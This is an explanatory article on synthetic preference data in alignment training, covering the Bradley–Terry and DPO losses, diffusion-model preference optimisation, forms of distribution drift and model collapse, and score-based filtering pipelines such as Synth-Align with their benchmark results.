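# Quality control for synthetic preference data and the risk of distribution drift in alignment training

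## Synthetic preference data and the ways a distribution can drift

Preference training is a late stage in building a generative model, in which the model learns from comparisons between outputs instead of from examples to imitate. After pretraining on large amounts of text, a language model can continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably answer helpfully or avoid inventing facts. Developers teach it to do so with preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output that was judged to be worse. This stage counts as part of alignment training because it aims to make the model behave as people want.

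People gave the verdicts in early versions of the method, but models now supply much of the material. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which gathered openly available preference data on a large scale, reports that over 99% of the samples contain prompts or responses that language models wrote. Synthetic preference data consists of pairs in which a model produced the prompt or image, the outputs, the verdict, or several of these. Quality control means finding and removing pairs that would teach the wrong thing.

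A separate worry is distribution drift, an unintended change in the range of outputs a model produces or in how often it produces each. For example, a chatbot's answers may grow longer with every update, or an image generator's portraits may converge on one face.

### What a pair contains, and who supplies it

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs entirely with language models. An eight-billion-parameter model received a randomly drawn persona, wrote a short conversation with a user who fit that description, and produced two candidate replies to the last turn. A larger model then compared the two replies 32 times in shuffled order, and its majority vote determined which reply was labeled as chosen.

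Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. In preference data for these models, the prompt includes the image, and the preference label compares two answers about it. Developers use these pairs mainly to reduce hallucination, in which a model confidently describes things that the image does not contain. *Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) describes a pipeline in which a model also generates the image.

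Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected 798,090 choices over 433,760 images. Nine image generators made most of the images, and ChatGPT rewrote most of the text prompts to remove contradictory style words. The images and prompts are therefore largely synthetic, but people made all the choices that determine what a model learns to favour.

Some verdicts involve no comparison. *PLURAL* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model reads one person's answers to a values survey, then writes a question the person might ask, an answer they would prefer, and an answer they would like less. The verdict is therefore set as the model writes the answers. In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) mention a similar method for images, in which developers degrade a good image and label the damaged copy as rejected.

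| Source | Prompt | Image in the prompt | Outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | language model | none | texts from a language model | language model, by majority of 32 votes |
| *PLURAL* | language model, from a person's survey answers | none | texts from a language model | built in when the model writes the answers |
| Wijaya and colleagues | language model | image generator | texts from several vision-language models | reward model |
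| Wu and colleagues | photo captions, and user prompts that ChatGPT rewrote | none | images from nine generators, plus photographs | people |

The generator is the model that produces the images or answers in a pair, and the judge is whatever scores or compares them. *Icon²* (2025) lists the usual judges: human annotators, a strong language model such as GPT-4, a reward model (a network that gives each output a numerical score), or the model being trained. The trained model, whose behaviour the pairs are meant to change, may be the generator, the judge, both or neither.

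### Why developers use synthetic pairs

The most obvious reason to use synthetic preference data is its lower cost. Banerjee and colleagues estimate from published payments to crowdworkers that a human-labelled pair costs about 1.30 dollars. They put their own synthetic pairs at one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. Nearly all of the synthetic cost came from judging the pairs. For the helpfulness set, judging accounted for 1,053 of the 1,068 dollars because every pair needed 32 votes from the larger model.

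They then trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on synthetic or human pairs bought with equal budgets. On helpfulness, synthetic pairs matched or beat human ones at every budget where they tested both, though most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars. Human pairs beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only at 13,000 dollars. On summaries, they never did. A language model scored the models in all these comparisons, so it is unclear how far people would have agreed.

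Human labelling is also slow. Wu and colleagues tested each candidate labeller on ranking 300 groups of images, hired 61% of the candidates, and had checkers re-examine at least a tenth of the tasks. A developer who uses a model instead doesn't need to recruit labellers and can rerun the model overnight when the instructions change.

Developers also want control over content. Wijaya and colleagues argue that synthetic data allows "precise control over specific image types", which matters most where real images are scarce. *TaP* (2025) describes a comparable pipeline for text. It generates Chinese preference pairs subject by subject, following an official catalogue of undergraduate degree programmes, because few Chinese preference datasets existed.

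### From verdicts to a loss function

To train on verdicts, developers need a rule that connects them to numbers. Most use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden rewards of two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, then

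$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95% of the time.

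Nobody can observe $r^*$. Developers can, however, fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a neural network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, so that its scores make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset of pairs, $y_w$ the chosen output, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset and $\log$ the natural logarithm. The difference inside the inner brackets is the score margin. A wide margin means that the judge finds the pair clear-cut, which is a statement about the judge and only indirectly about the pair.

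In the older procedure a second stage follows. Reinforcement learning adjusts the trained model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term rewards high scores, and the second penalizes moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between the two models' distributions, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits drift by keeping the trained model in the region where the reward model's scores are still accurate and by stopping the outputs from shrinking to a few high-scoring answers.

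Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models, $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible output. But it is the same for both outputs in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except probabilities from the two models:

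$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction is an output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The logarithm of this fraction, called the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the output more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

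An example with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, shows what this loss does and does not constrain. Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is −2 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is now $0.1\times(-2) - 0.1\times(-6) = 0.4$. Since $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.599, the loss has fallen to about 0.513.

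The chosen answer is now about seven times less likely than it was at the start, since $e^{-2}$ is about 0.135, and the rejected answer is about 400 times less likely. Training still appears to be going well if judged by the loss alone, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +2 and −2 would give the same 0.513, although the chosen answer would then be about seven times more likely. Because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one, the probability the two answers lost has gone to outputs outside the pair, which no judge has evaluated. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it is one reason the origin of the pairs matters.

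### The version for image generators

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many small steps. In training, a network sees an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, written $x_t$ for noise level $t$, and learns a prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ of that noise. DPO cannot take such a model as it stands, because the probability of a finished image involves every path of half-cleaned images that could lead to it; Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, call the calculation intractable. The adaptation, Diffusion-DPO, uses Jensen's inequality to replace the loss over whole paths with an upper bound that needs only single steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the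 remaining algebra. Each step follows a Gaussian distribution with the same variance under both models, so its log-ratio reduces to a difference between squared prediction errors, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\omega_t\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta_k = \|\epsilon^k - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^k,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^k - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^k,t)\|^2$$

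where $k$ is $w$ for the chosen image or $l$ for the rejected one, and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. $\Delta_k$ says how much worse the trained model predicts the noise in an image than the reference model does. Training pushes $\Delta_w$ down and $\Delta_l$ up. As with text, only the difference counts, and the loss can fall while the model gets worse at reconstructing both images.

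Two toy experiments show that a model's outputs can drift even when every preference label is correct. Wang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points lying on a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then fine-tuned it on pairs that always favoured the right half of the circle. The outputs moved to the right, but many left the circle altogether. Jiang and colleagues used four good and four bad clusters of points, and found that long training made the model lose some of the clusters it should have kept. Both groups were proposing rival methods, so they had reason to look for such failures, and their toy data is much simpler than photographs.

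### Three gaps that go by the name of drift

Those toy failures happen within a single training run. Papers on synthetic pairs use "drift" and "shift" for several mismatches that can cause or worsen these failures, three of which are worth distinguishing.

Preference pairs can differ from the trained model's own outputs. In the standard DPO recipe, both outputs in a pair come from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets that other models wrote. For such cases, Rafailov and colleagues recommended first fitting the reference model to the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that a fixed set of pairs can induce distribution shift, and contrasts it with on-policy pairs, which developers sample afresh from the current model. *P²-DPO* (2026) measures the gap for vision-language models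 on a scale where large negative values mark pairs far from the base model. An existing set of human-feedback pairs averaged −58.52. Two on-policy sets averaged 12.35 and 45.58, although 44% of the pairs in the higher-scoring set were still negative.

A gap can also open between successive rounds of generating, judging and training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains how this happens in iterative DPO. The model from round $t$ usually becomes the reference model for round $t+1$, so if noisy judgments have distorted it, the next round measures distance from the distorted model. Small shifts then accumulate unnoticed. If three rounds each lower an answer's log-probability by 2, the answer becomes about 400 times less likely than in the original model, but the log-ratio within each round shows only a factor of about seven. *SAIL* (2026) describes an image generator that makes and ranks its own pairs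 over several rounds. It names "distributional collapse" as a risk of this procedure and mixes in earlier preference data to counter it.

The remaining gap is between the judge's preferences and people's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines it using $g(y_1,y_2\mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\tilde g(y_1,y_2\mid x)$, the probability that an AI judge does. The judge is biased wherever the two differ. Known biases of language-model judges include preferences for longer answers, for answers from models like themselves, and for whichever answer comes first. Shuffling the order, as Banerjee and colleagues did, addresses only the last of these.

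Treating $g$ as a probability matters because people disagree. The annotators of Wu and colleagues agreed on 93% of comparisons between images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and from GLIDE, an older generator, but on only 65% when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. Banerjee and colleagues had two people label 50 comparisons per task, and they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries. The language model that scored the finished models agreed with each person between 66% and 78% of the time, about as often as the two people agreed with each other, though the sample was very small. Banerjee and colleagues did not run the same test on the other judge, which labelled the training pairs. About nine in ten of that judge's votes matched its own majority verdict, but this consistency does not rule out bias.

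Sampling new pairs from the trained model in every round keeps the pairs close to the model's outputs, but it may widen another gap, because errors can carry over from one round to the next and each round applies the same judge's bias again.

Researchers disagree about which of these gaps is dangerous and how to contain it. Some hold that training on generated data distorts a model, and that repeated training on it leads towards model collapse, a loss of quality or variety. Others consider generated pairs good enough, provided that a competent judge scores them and developers discard the poor ones. A third position is that selection itself causes drift, since keeping only the outputs a judge scores highest can narrow their range even when each one is good. A fourth is that human labels and real data have to stay in the mix, because without them nobody can measure or correct a judge's bias.

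## The case that training on generated data distorts a model

When a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, the new model learns from an imperfect copy of the original data in which the errors are unmarked. If the new model then generates training data for a third, that model inherits the old errors and adds its own. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls this process model collapse and divides it into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, meaning the rare outputs. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variety.

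According to this argument, a loop that trains models on generated data would lose information even if every output passed inspection, because the damage lies in which outputs appear and how often. Shumailov and colleagues argue that such a loop must collapse, even under almost ideal conditions for learning.

### Three errors that recur in every round

They trace the process to three errors. Statistical approximation error, which they treat as the main cause, arises because a finite dataset misses some of what its generator could have produced. Only an infinite sample would remove it. Functional expressivity error comes from a model's limited capacity. Their example is a model that can represent only one bell curve, fitted to data that form two separate ones. Even with unlimited data, that model puts probability in the gap between the two curves, where there was little data or none. Functional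 approximation error comes from biases in the training algorithm and the objective, which can make a model miss the right answer even with unlimited data and ample capacity.

These errors interact. A more flexible model may correct for noise in its data, but it may also learn the noise and reproduce it in the next round of training data.

### Why rare outputs go first

Sampling error is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers to some question recommend seeing a doctor, and a developer draws 100 answers to train the next model. The chance that none of them includes the recommendation is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that copies its data exactly gives the recommendation a probability of zero. Later rounds can't bring it back without outside data, because their training answers all come from models that never produce it.

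An answer that survives the first round can still be lost in the next. It has about a 53% chance of being gone after two rounds and 62% after three. Averaged over many parallel runs, its share stays at 1%, because the runs in which it spreads balance those in which it dies out. But every run eventually ends with a single answer, and there is only a 1% chance that it will be this one. Shumailov and colleagues prove the general result by treating the rounds as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. The chain can leave any state except those in which every sample is the same.

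Larger samples help, but an output's survival depends on how many times it is expected to appear. With 1,000 samples, the 1% answer is almost certain to get through the first round, but a 0.1% answer is about as likely to be lost as the 1% answer was with the smaller sample. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times the word occurred in the original corpus.

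Continuous quantities lose their spread in a similar way. When a model fits a bell curve to its data and samples the next dataset from that curve, its estimate of the variance is right on average in each round, but errors multiply from round to round. An estimate that is 10% too high followed by one 10% too low leaves $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$ of the original variance, and such losses accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance tends to zero with probability one. Suresh and colleagues put the time at roughly $n$ rounds when each round uses $n$ samples, which is slow if $n$ is large.

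Unlike an exact copier, a real network gives some probability to outputs that were missing from its training data, so a lost answer may reappear. But these outputs are the network's extrapolations and may never have been in the original distribution.

### What the early experiments found

Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, simulated a web filling up with generated images. Martínez, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, credit them with the first measurement of this kind. Hataya and colleagues started with ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,400 images per category from prompts such as "A photo of African elephant", then replaced 20, 40, 80 or 100% of the photographs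 with generated images. As a control, they made the same replacements with WebVision photographs, which other researchers had collected by searching the web for the category names. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-50, on real test photographs.

| Share of ImageNet photographs replaced | Replaced with generated images | Replaced with other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.7% | 75.7% |
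| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 61.3% |

At 80% replacement, accuracy fell by 10.4 points with generated images and by 7.4 points with ordinary photographs, so most of the loss came from switching to a different dataset. The result was different at full replacement, where training failed partly because some category names are ambiguous. For example, "titi" is a monkey in ImageNet but also a name for people, plants and places, and the generator produced images of many different things.

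Hataya and colleagues' test on image generation is closer to the subject of drift. They trained small diffusion models on the contaminated sets and measured precision (roughly, how many generated images fall close to real ones) and recall (how much of the range of real images the generated ones cover). Between no replacement and full replacement, precision rose from 0.665 to 0.831 while recall fell from 0.644 to 0.364. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common quality score where lower is better, improved from 14.9 to 11.0 at 40% replacement and was still better than its starting value at 80%. A developer watching only that score would have concluded that the contamination helped. More varied prompts recovered little of the lost range.

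Hataya and colleagues ran a single round of training on generated data. Shumailov and colleagues, who first circulated their work in 2023 as *The Curse of Recursion*, ran repeated rounds with text. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then used the model to generate a continuation for each block of 64 tokens (word fragments) in the training text, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for up to nine generations.

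The study measured performance by perplexity on real text, which is low when a model finds the text predictable. The untuned model scored 115 and the model tuned on real text scored 34. When later generations saw no original data, performance worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance worsened only slightly. Later models wrote more sequences that the first model would have found very likely, but also some that it would never have written. Given a passage on church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help and doubled the perplexity.

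Part of the narrowing may come from the text generation method. The theory assumes random sampling, but the experiment used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so leaves out rare ones. The model was also very small, even for its time.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues studied image generators trained repeatedly on their own outputs. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) cites them for the finding that generative models often degrade under such training. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) group the MAD paper with the work of Shumailov and colleagues in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*. They say both study the extreme case, where each round's data come entirely from the previous round's model, and call the resulting collapse severe.

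### Newer image generators can be worse sources of data

All of these experiments used generators that now look primitive, and better ones might leave less out. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* with thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories from the category's name. The researchers then trained a classifier on each model's images and tested it on real photographs.

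A classifier trained on photographs reached 73.0% accuracy. When it was trained on generated images instead, accuracy was 45.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 19.3% with Flux-dev (2024) and 9.9% with Qwen-Image (2025). The decline was not steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) reached 39.4% and beat two models from 2023. But no later model matched Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the four later models that were also tested on object detection fell short of it there too.

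The classifiers had learned their training images well. The one trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 97.9% on new pictures from the same model. Classifiers trained on real photographs could also classify generated images fairly easily. Individual generated images therefore look right, but the collection as a whole is flawed. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured how many real photographs had at least one generated image nearby, and found that images from the weaker sources often clustered in a few regions and left much of the real range empty. Newer models tended to place the object in the centre, in front of a blurred or plain background.

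To find out what else had degraded, they trained classifiers on images altered to keep only shape, small patches of texture, coarse detail or fine detail. Of these, only texture and fine detail had degraded. Some of the lost detail comes from the autoencoder, which compresses images for the generator and expands them again. Passing real photographs through one lowered accuracy in the fine-detail test by about 14 points. But the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL and Flux did almost equally badly, so compression cannot explain the decline over the years.

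Prompts account for part of the problem. When the generators were given detailed captions that a language model had written from real photographs, coverage and shape improved a good deal, especially for models that had done badly with bare category names. Texture hardly improved. Adamkiewicz and colleagues point out that this remedy requires real photographs, which synthetic data was supposed to make unnecessary.

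None of these generators was trained on its own output, so the study shows narrow output, not collapse over generations. The newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and training all at once, so the study can't isolate what made them narrower. Its results do weaken the assumption that better image quality will solve the problem.

### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

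The most important reply concerns what happens to the old data. In the general setup of Shumailov and colleagues, each round can draw data in any proportion from the newly fitted model, the previous round's distribution and the original distribution. Their diagram shows new data being added to the old, as happens on the internet. Their two main mathematical results, however, assume that all the data comes from the newly fitted model, so each round discards all earlier data.

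Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied the alternative, in which real and synthetic data accumulate. A small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that each round's model only estimates an average from $n$ samples, and let one unit be the expected squared error of an estimate from $n$ real samples. If each new batch replaces the last, every round adds an independent error of one unit, and after ten batches the error is ten units. If the developer keeps all batches, the second makes up half of the pool. Its new error moves the estimate only half as far, which adds a quarter of a unit. The third batch adds a ninth. After ten batches the error is

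$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 1.55$$

and however long the loop runs, it never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Dey and Donoho (2024) put this constant in the title of a paper, *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, which Wu, Zhou and Su list among the proofs that mixing in real data limits the damage. They list similar results for several other families of models. The doctor's recommendation is safe too: if it occurs in the original data, it stays in the pool for good.

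Keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit, but it does not make the generated data informative. Ten batches of real data would have cut the error to a tenth of a unit. The accumulated pool is just as large but has more than fifteen times that error.

### What counts as collapse

Whether the accumulating loop has collapsed therefore depends on the comparison: its error is 1.55 times that of the first model, or 15.5 times that of a model with as much real data. Confusion of this kind is the subject of a position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who discuss how the meaning of the term shifts between studies. (Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, as did Rafailov of the DPO paper, so these replies do not come from unconnected groups.)

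The definitions conflict. Shumailov and colleagues count losing the tails of the distribution as early collapse. Wu, Zhou and Su say that a model collapses if its error, divided by the error of a model trained on equally many real samples, grows without limit as the rounds continue. On their definition, a model whose error levels off at five times that of the real-data model has not collapsed, though it may have lost many rare outputs. *Forgetting is Everywhere* uses the broadest definition of the three, counting any change in a model's predictions from training on self-generated data as forgetting. This makes degradation inevitable by definition, as the paper admits, and does not show how large the degradation is.

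Much of the disagreement over whether collapse is inevitable is about how far the proofs apply. In the simple models they cover, replacing all the training data with generated data in every round destroys the original distribution as the number of rounds grows without limit. But developers don't have to train this way, and a result about unlimited rounds doesn't establish how much distortion to expect by the third.

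### Loops among several models

Developers rarely train a model only on its own outputs, and Wu, Zhou and Su extend the theory to groups of models that learn from one another. They draw each model as a point and each flow of data as an arrow. Stable sources are points without incoming arrows: real data, and frozen models that learned from real data once and no longer update. A closed loop is a group of models that learn from one another without data from a stable source. According to their theorems, every model in a closed loop collapses, as does every model that learns from the loop, directly or through others, while all other models avoid collapse.

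A model that trains only on synthetic data can be safe if all of that data ultimately comes from stable sources, but a model with a large share of real data can still collapse if one of its other sources is a closed loop. In one simulated network, a frozen model taught several others, and no model's error rose above five times the benchmark. When the researchers let the frozen model learn from one of its students, the worst error passed 80 times the benchmark within 50 rounds.

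The theorems cover linear regression and a broader class of classical estimators. They assume that each model can represent the truth, which leaves mainly the error from finite samples out of the three. Trials with small image generators on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, showed the same pattern.

### What carries over to preference training

Preference training differs from these loops in several ways, beginning with the number of rounds. Suresh and colleagues estimate that a bell curve refitted to 10,000 samples each round would take about 10,000 rounds to lose its spread. Iterative DPO runs for only a few rounds, so late collapse from sampling error alone seems unlikely. But early losses don't require many rounds. In the example of the doctor's recommendation, the first round accounted for more than half of the risk over three rounds.

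The closest experimental evidence comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who fine-tuned a pretrained model on generated data and found that it degraded, although they remark that one might have expected it to change only moderately. But their models learned by imitation, which makes whatever is missing from the data less likely. DPO trains on the difference between two outputs, so it doesn't penalize an answer just because the pairs leave it out, although likelihood displacement can still change that answer's probability in ways that nobody checked.

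The reference model gives further protection, at least in theory. In the ideal solution from which DPO is derived, any output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero as long as rewards are finite, but that probability can become very small. If $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer with a 1% probability under the reference model has a reward half a point below that of all the others, its probability falls by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or nearly 150, to about one in 15,000. This loss comes from the judge, not from sampling error, and the argument that selection itself causes drift starts there.

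Iterative DPO usually updates the reference model each round, which also weakens the protection. This resembles letting the frozen teacher in Wu, Zhou and Su's theory learn from its student. The parallel is loose, since a reference model restrains training and supplies no data, but it gives a reason to keep the original model as the reference.

Shumailov and colleagues warn about indiscriminate use of generated content, but preference pairs also include judgments of which output is better. Those judgments work as outside data if they draw on something the generator lacks, such as human labels, but not if the same model generates and judges the outputs. When both images in a pair have the same smooth, impoverished texture, that flaw adds equally to both rewards and cancels out of the Bradley–Terry difference. Such pairs should teach the flaw less strongly than imitation would, but they cannot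 correct it.

That cancellation does not apply to images in the prompt. In pipelines like that of Wijaya and colleagues, a vision-language model receives generated images during preference training but real photographs in use. The classifiers that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on generated images failed on real ones. A vision-language model's earlier training on many real photographs should soften the effect, but the generated images are already narrow in the first round, before any loop begins.

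## The case that scoring and filtering make generated pairs good enough

Many developers of preference data would reply to the warnings about collapse that they filter what they generate. They generate several candidates for each prompt, have a judge score them, and train only on those selected by score. If this works, the generator's best output matters more than its average output, and a flawed generator can still supply good pairs.

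### Finding the good answers among the bad

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much selection can help on a task with checkable answers. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 symmetric matrices (five numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). A prediction counted as correct if it was close enough to the true values. They compared the model's single answer for each matrix with an answer chosen from 50 candidates.

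| Allowed error | Single answer | Best of 50, chosen by a judge with the true values | Best of 50, chosen by the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9% | 90.4% | 65.9% |
| 1% | 20.2% | 60.4% | 19.2% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 22.9% | 2.4% |

At the 1% tolerance, the model's candidates included a correct answer three times as often as the model gave one when asked for a single answer. The model's own confidence did not help identify which candidate was correct.

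Sampling only a few candidates can also help. If a generator answers well 20% of the time, four independent attempts will include at least one good answer with probability $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misreads a prompt once will probably misread it again, so the actual gain is smaller.

The argument also holds only if judging an answer is easier than producing one. Feng and colleagues assume this of both people and machines, and it is plausible for many tasks. A reader can spot a contradiction in an essay they could not have written, and a computer can test a program by running it. The eigenvalue experiment doesn't test this assumption. Its judge had the true values, so the 60.4% is a ceiling on what selection from those candidates could achieve. The assumption is less obvious for questions about images, because checking an answer takes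 about as careful a look at the image as writing one.

Developers began using models to judge preference pairs well before they worried much about collapse. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticised and revised its own answers according to written principles, and a model then used such principles to decide which of two answers was less harmful. Human labellers still judged helpfulness. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, applied AI feedback more broadly. It contains four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of different models and scored by GPT-4 for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers could then pair a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

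### Synth-Align, step by step

Wijaya and colleagues extended this generate-score-pair pattern to vision-language models. They cite work by Hataya and by Shumailov as reason for concern about synthetic data without quality control. Their pipeline, Synth-Align (also called PDS-DPO), uses a reward model as a filter at two points.

GPT-4 writes prompts for an image generator on ten topics, including art, school, transport and weather. Stable Diffusion 3 draws each prompt four times, at guidance scales of 5, 7, 9 and 11. The guidance scale controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt, and high values can make images look unnatural. ImageReward, a reward model trained on human feedback about generated images, scores all four, and the pipeline keeps only the highest-scoring image. For a prompt about an elderly couple feeding ducks, the image at scale 7 scored 2.23, while the one at scale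 9, in which the couple seem to be standing in the water, scored −0.18.

GPT-4 then writes a question about the selected image, drawing on the original text prompt. Four versions of LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, receive the image and the question and each write an answer. A reward model called ArmoRM scores the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. In symbols, for images $I_1,\dots,I_4$ and answers $y_1,\dots,y_4$,

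$$I^* = \arg\max_{I_j} R_{\text{img}}(I_j),\qquad y_w = \arg\max_{y_j} R_{\text{resp}}(y_j),\qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y_j} R_{\text{resp}}(y_j)$$

where $\arg\max$ picks the candidate with the highest score and $\arg\min$ the one with the lowest. Wijaya and colleagues built about 9,000 pairs this way and used them to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, an earlier model from the same family, with DPO.

### Fewer hallucinations on most measures

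The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B performed before and after this training. The first five rows measure hallucination, and the rest measure general skill at answering questions about images.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 51.0 | 25.0 |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object (lower is better) | 66.8 | 40.7 |
| Object HalBench, invented share of all objects mentioned (lower is better) | 12.7 | 24.8 |
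| POPE, questions on whether an object is present | 85.9 | 87.6 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| MM-Vet | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 56.9 |

Synth-Align halved the base model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4V compares a model's answers with human ones. The resulting rate was lower than those of GPT-4V (28.1) and RLAIF-V (29.2), a rival method that trains the same base model on verdicts from open vision-language models. The gain was much smaller on AMBER, which doesn't use a language model as judge. Synth-Align's accuracy there was 73.4, while RLAIF-V and two other rivals trained on the same base model, CLIP-DPO and POVID, scored between 76.8 and 82.9.

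The two Object HalBench figures are hard to reconcile. After training, fewer descriptions contained an invented object, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented doubled. The object-level rate is about a fifth of the description-level rate for the six other models in the comparison, but about three-fifths for Synth-Align. The trained model may write a different kind of description, perhaps mentioning fewer objects, or the measurements may not be comparable.

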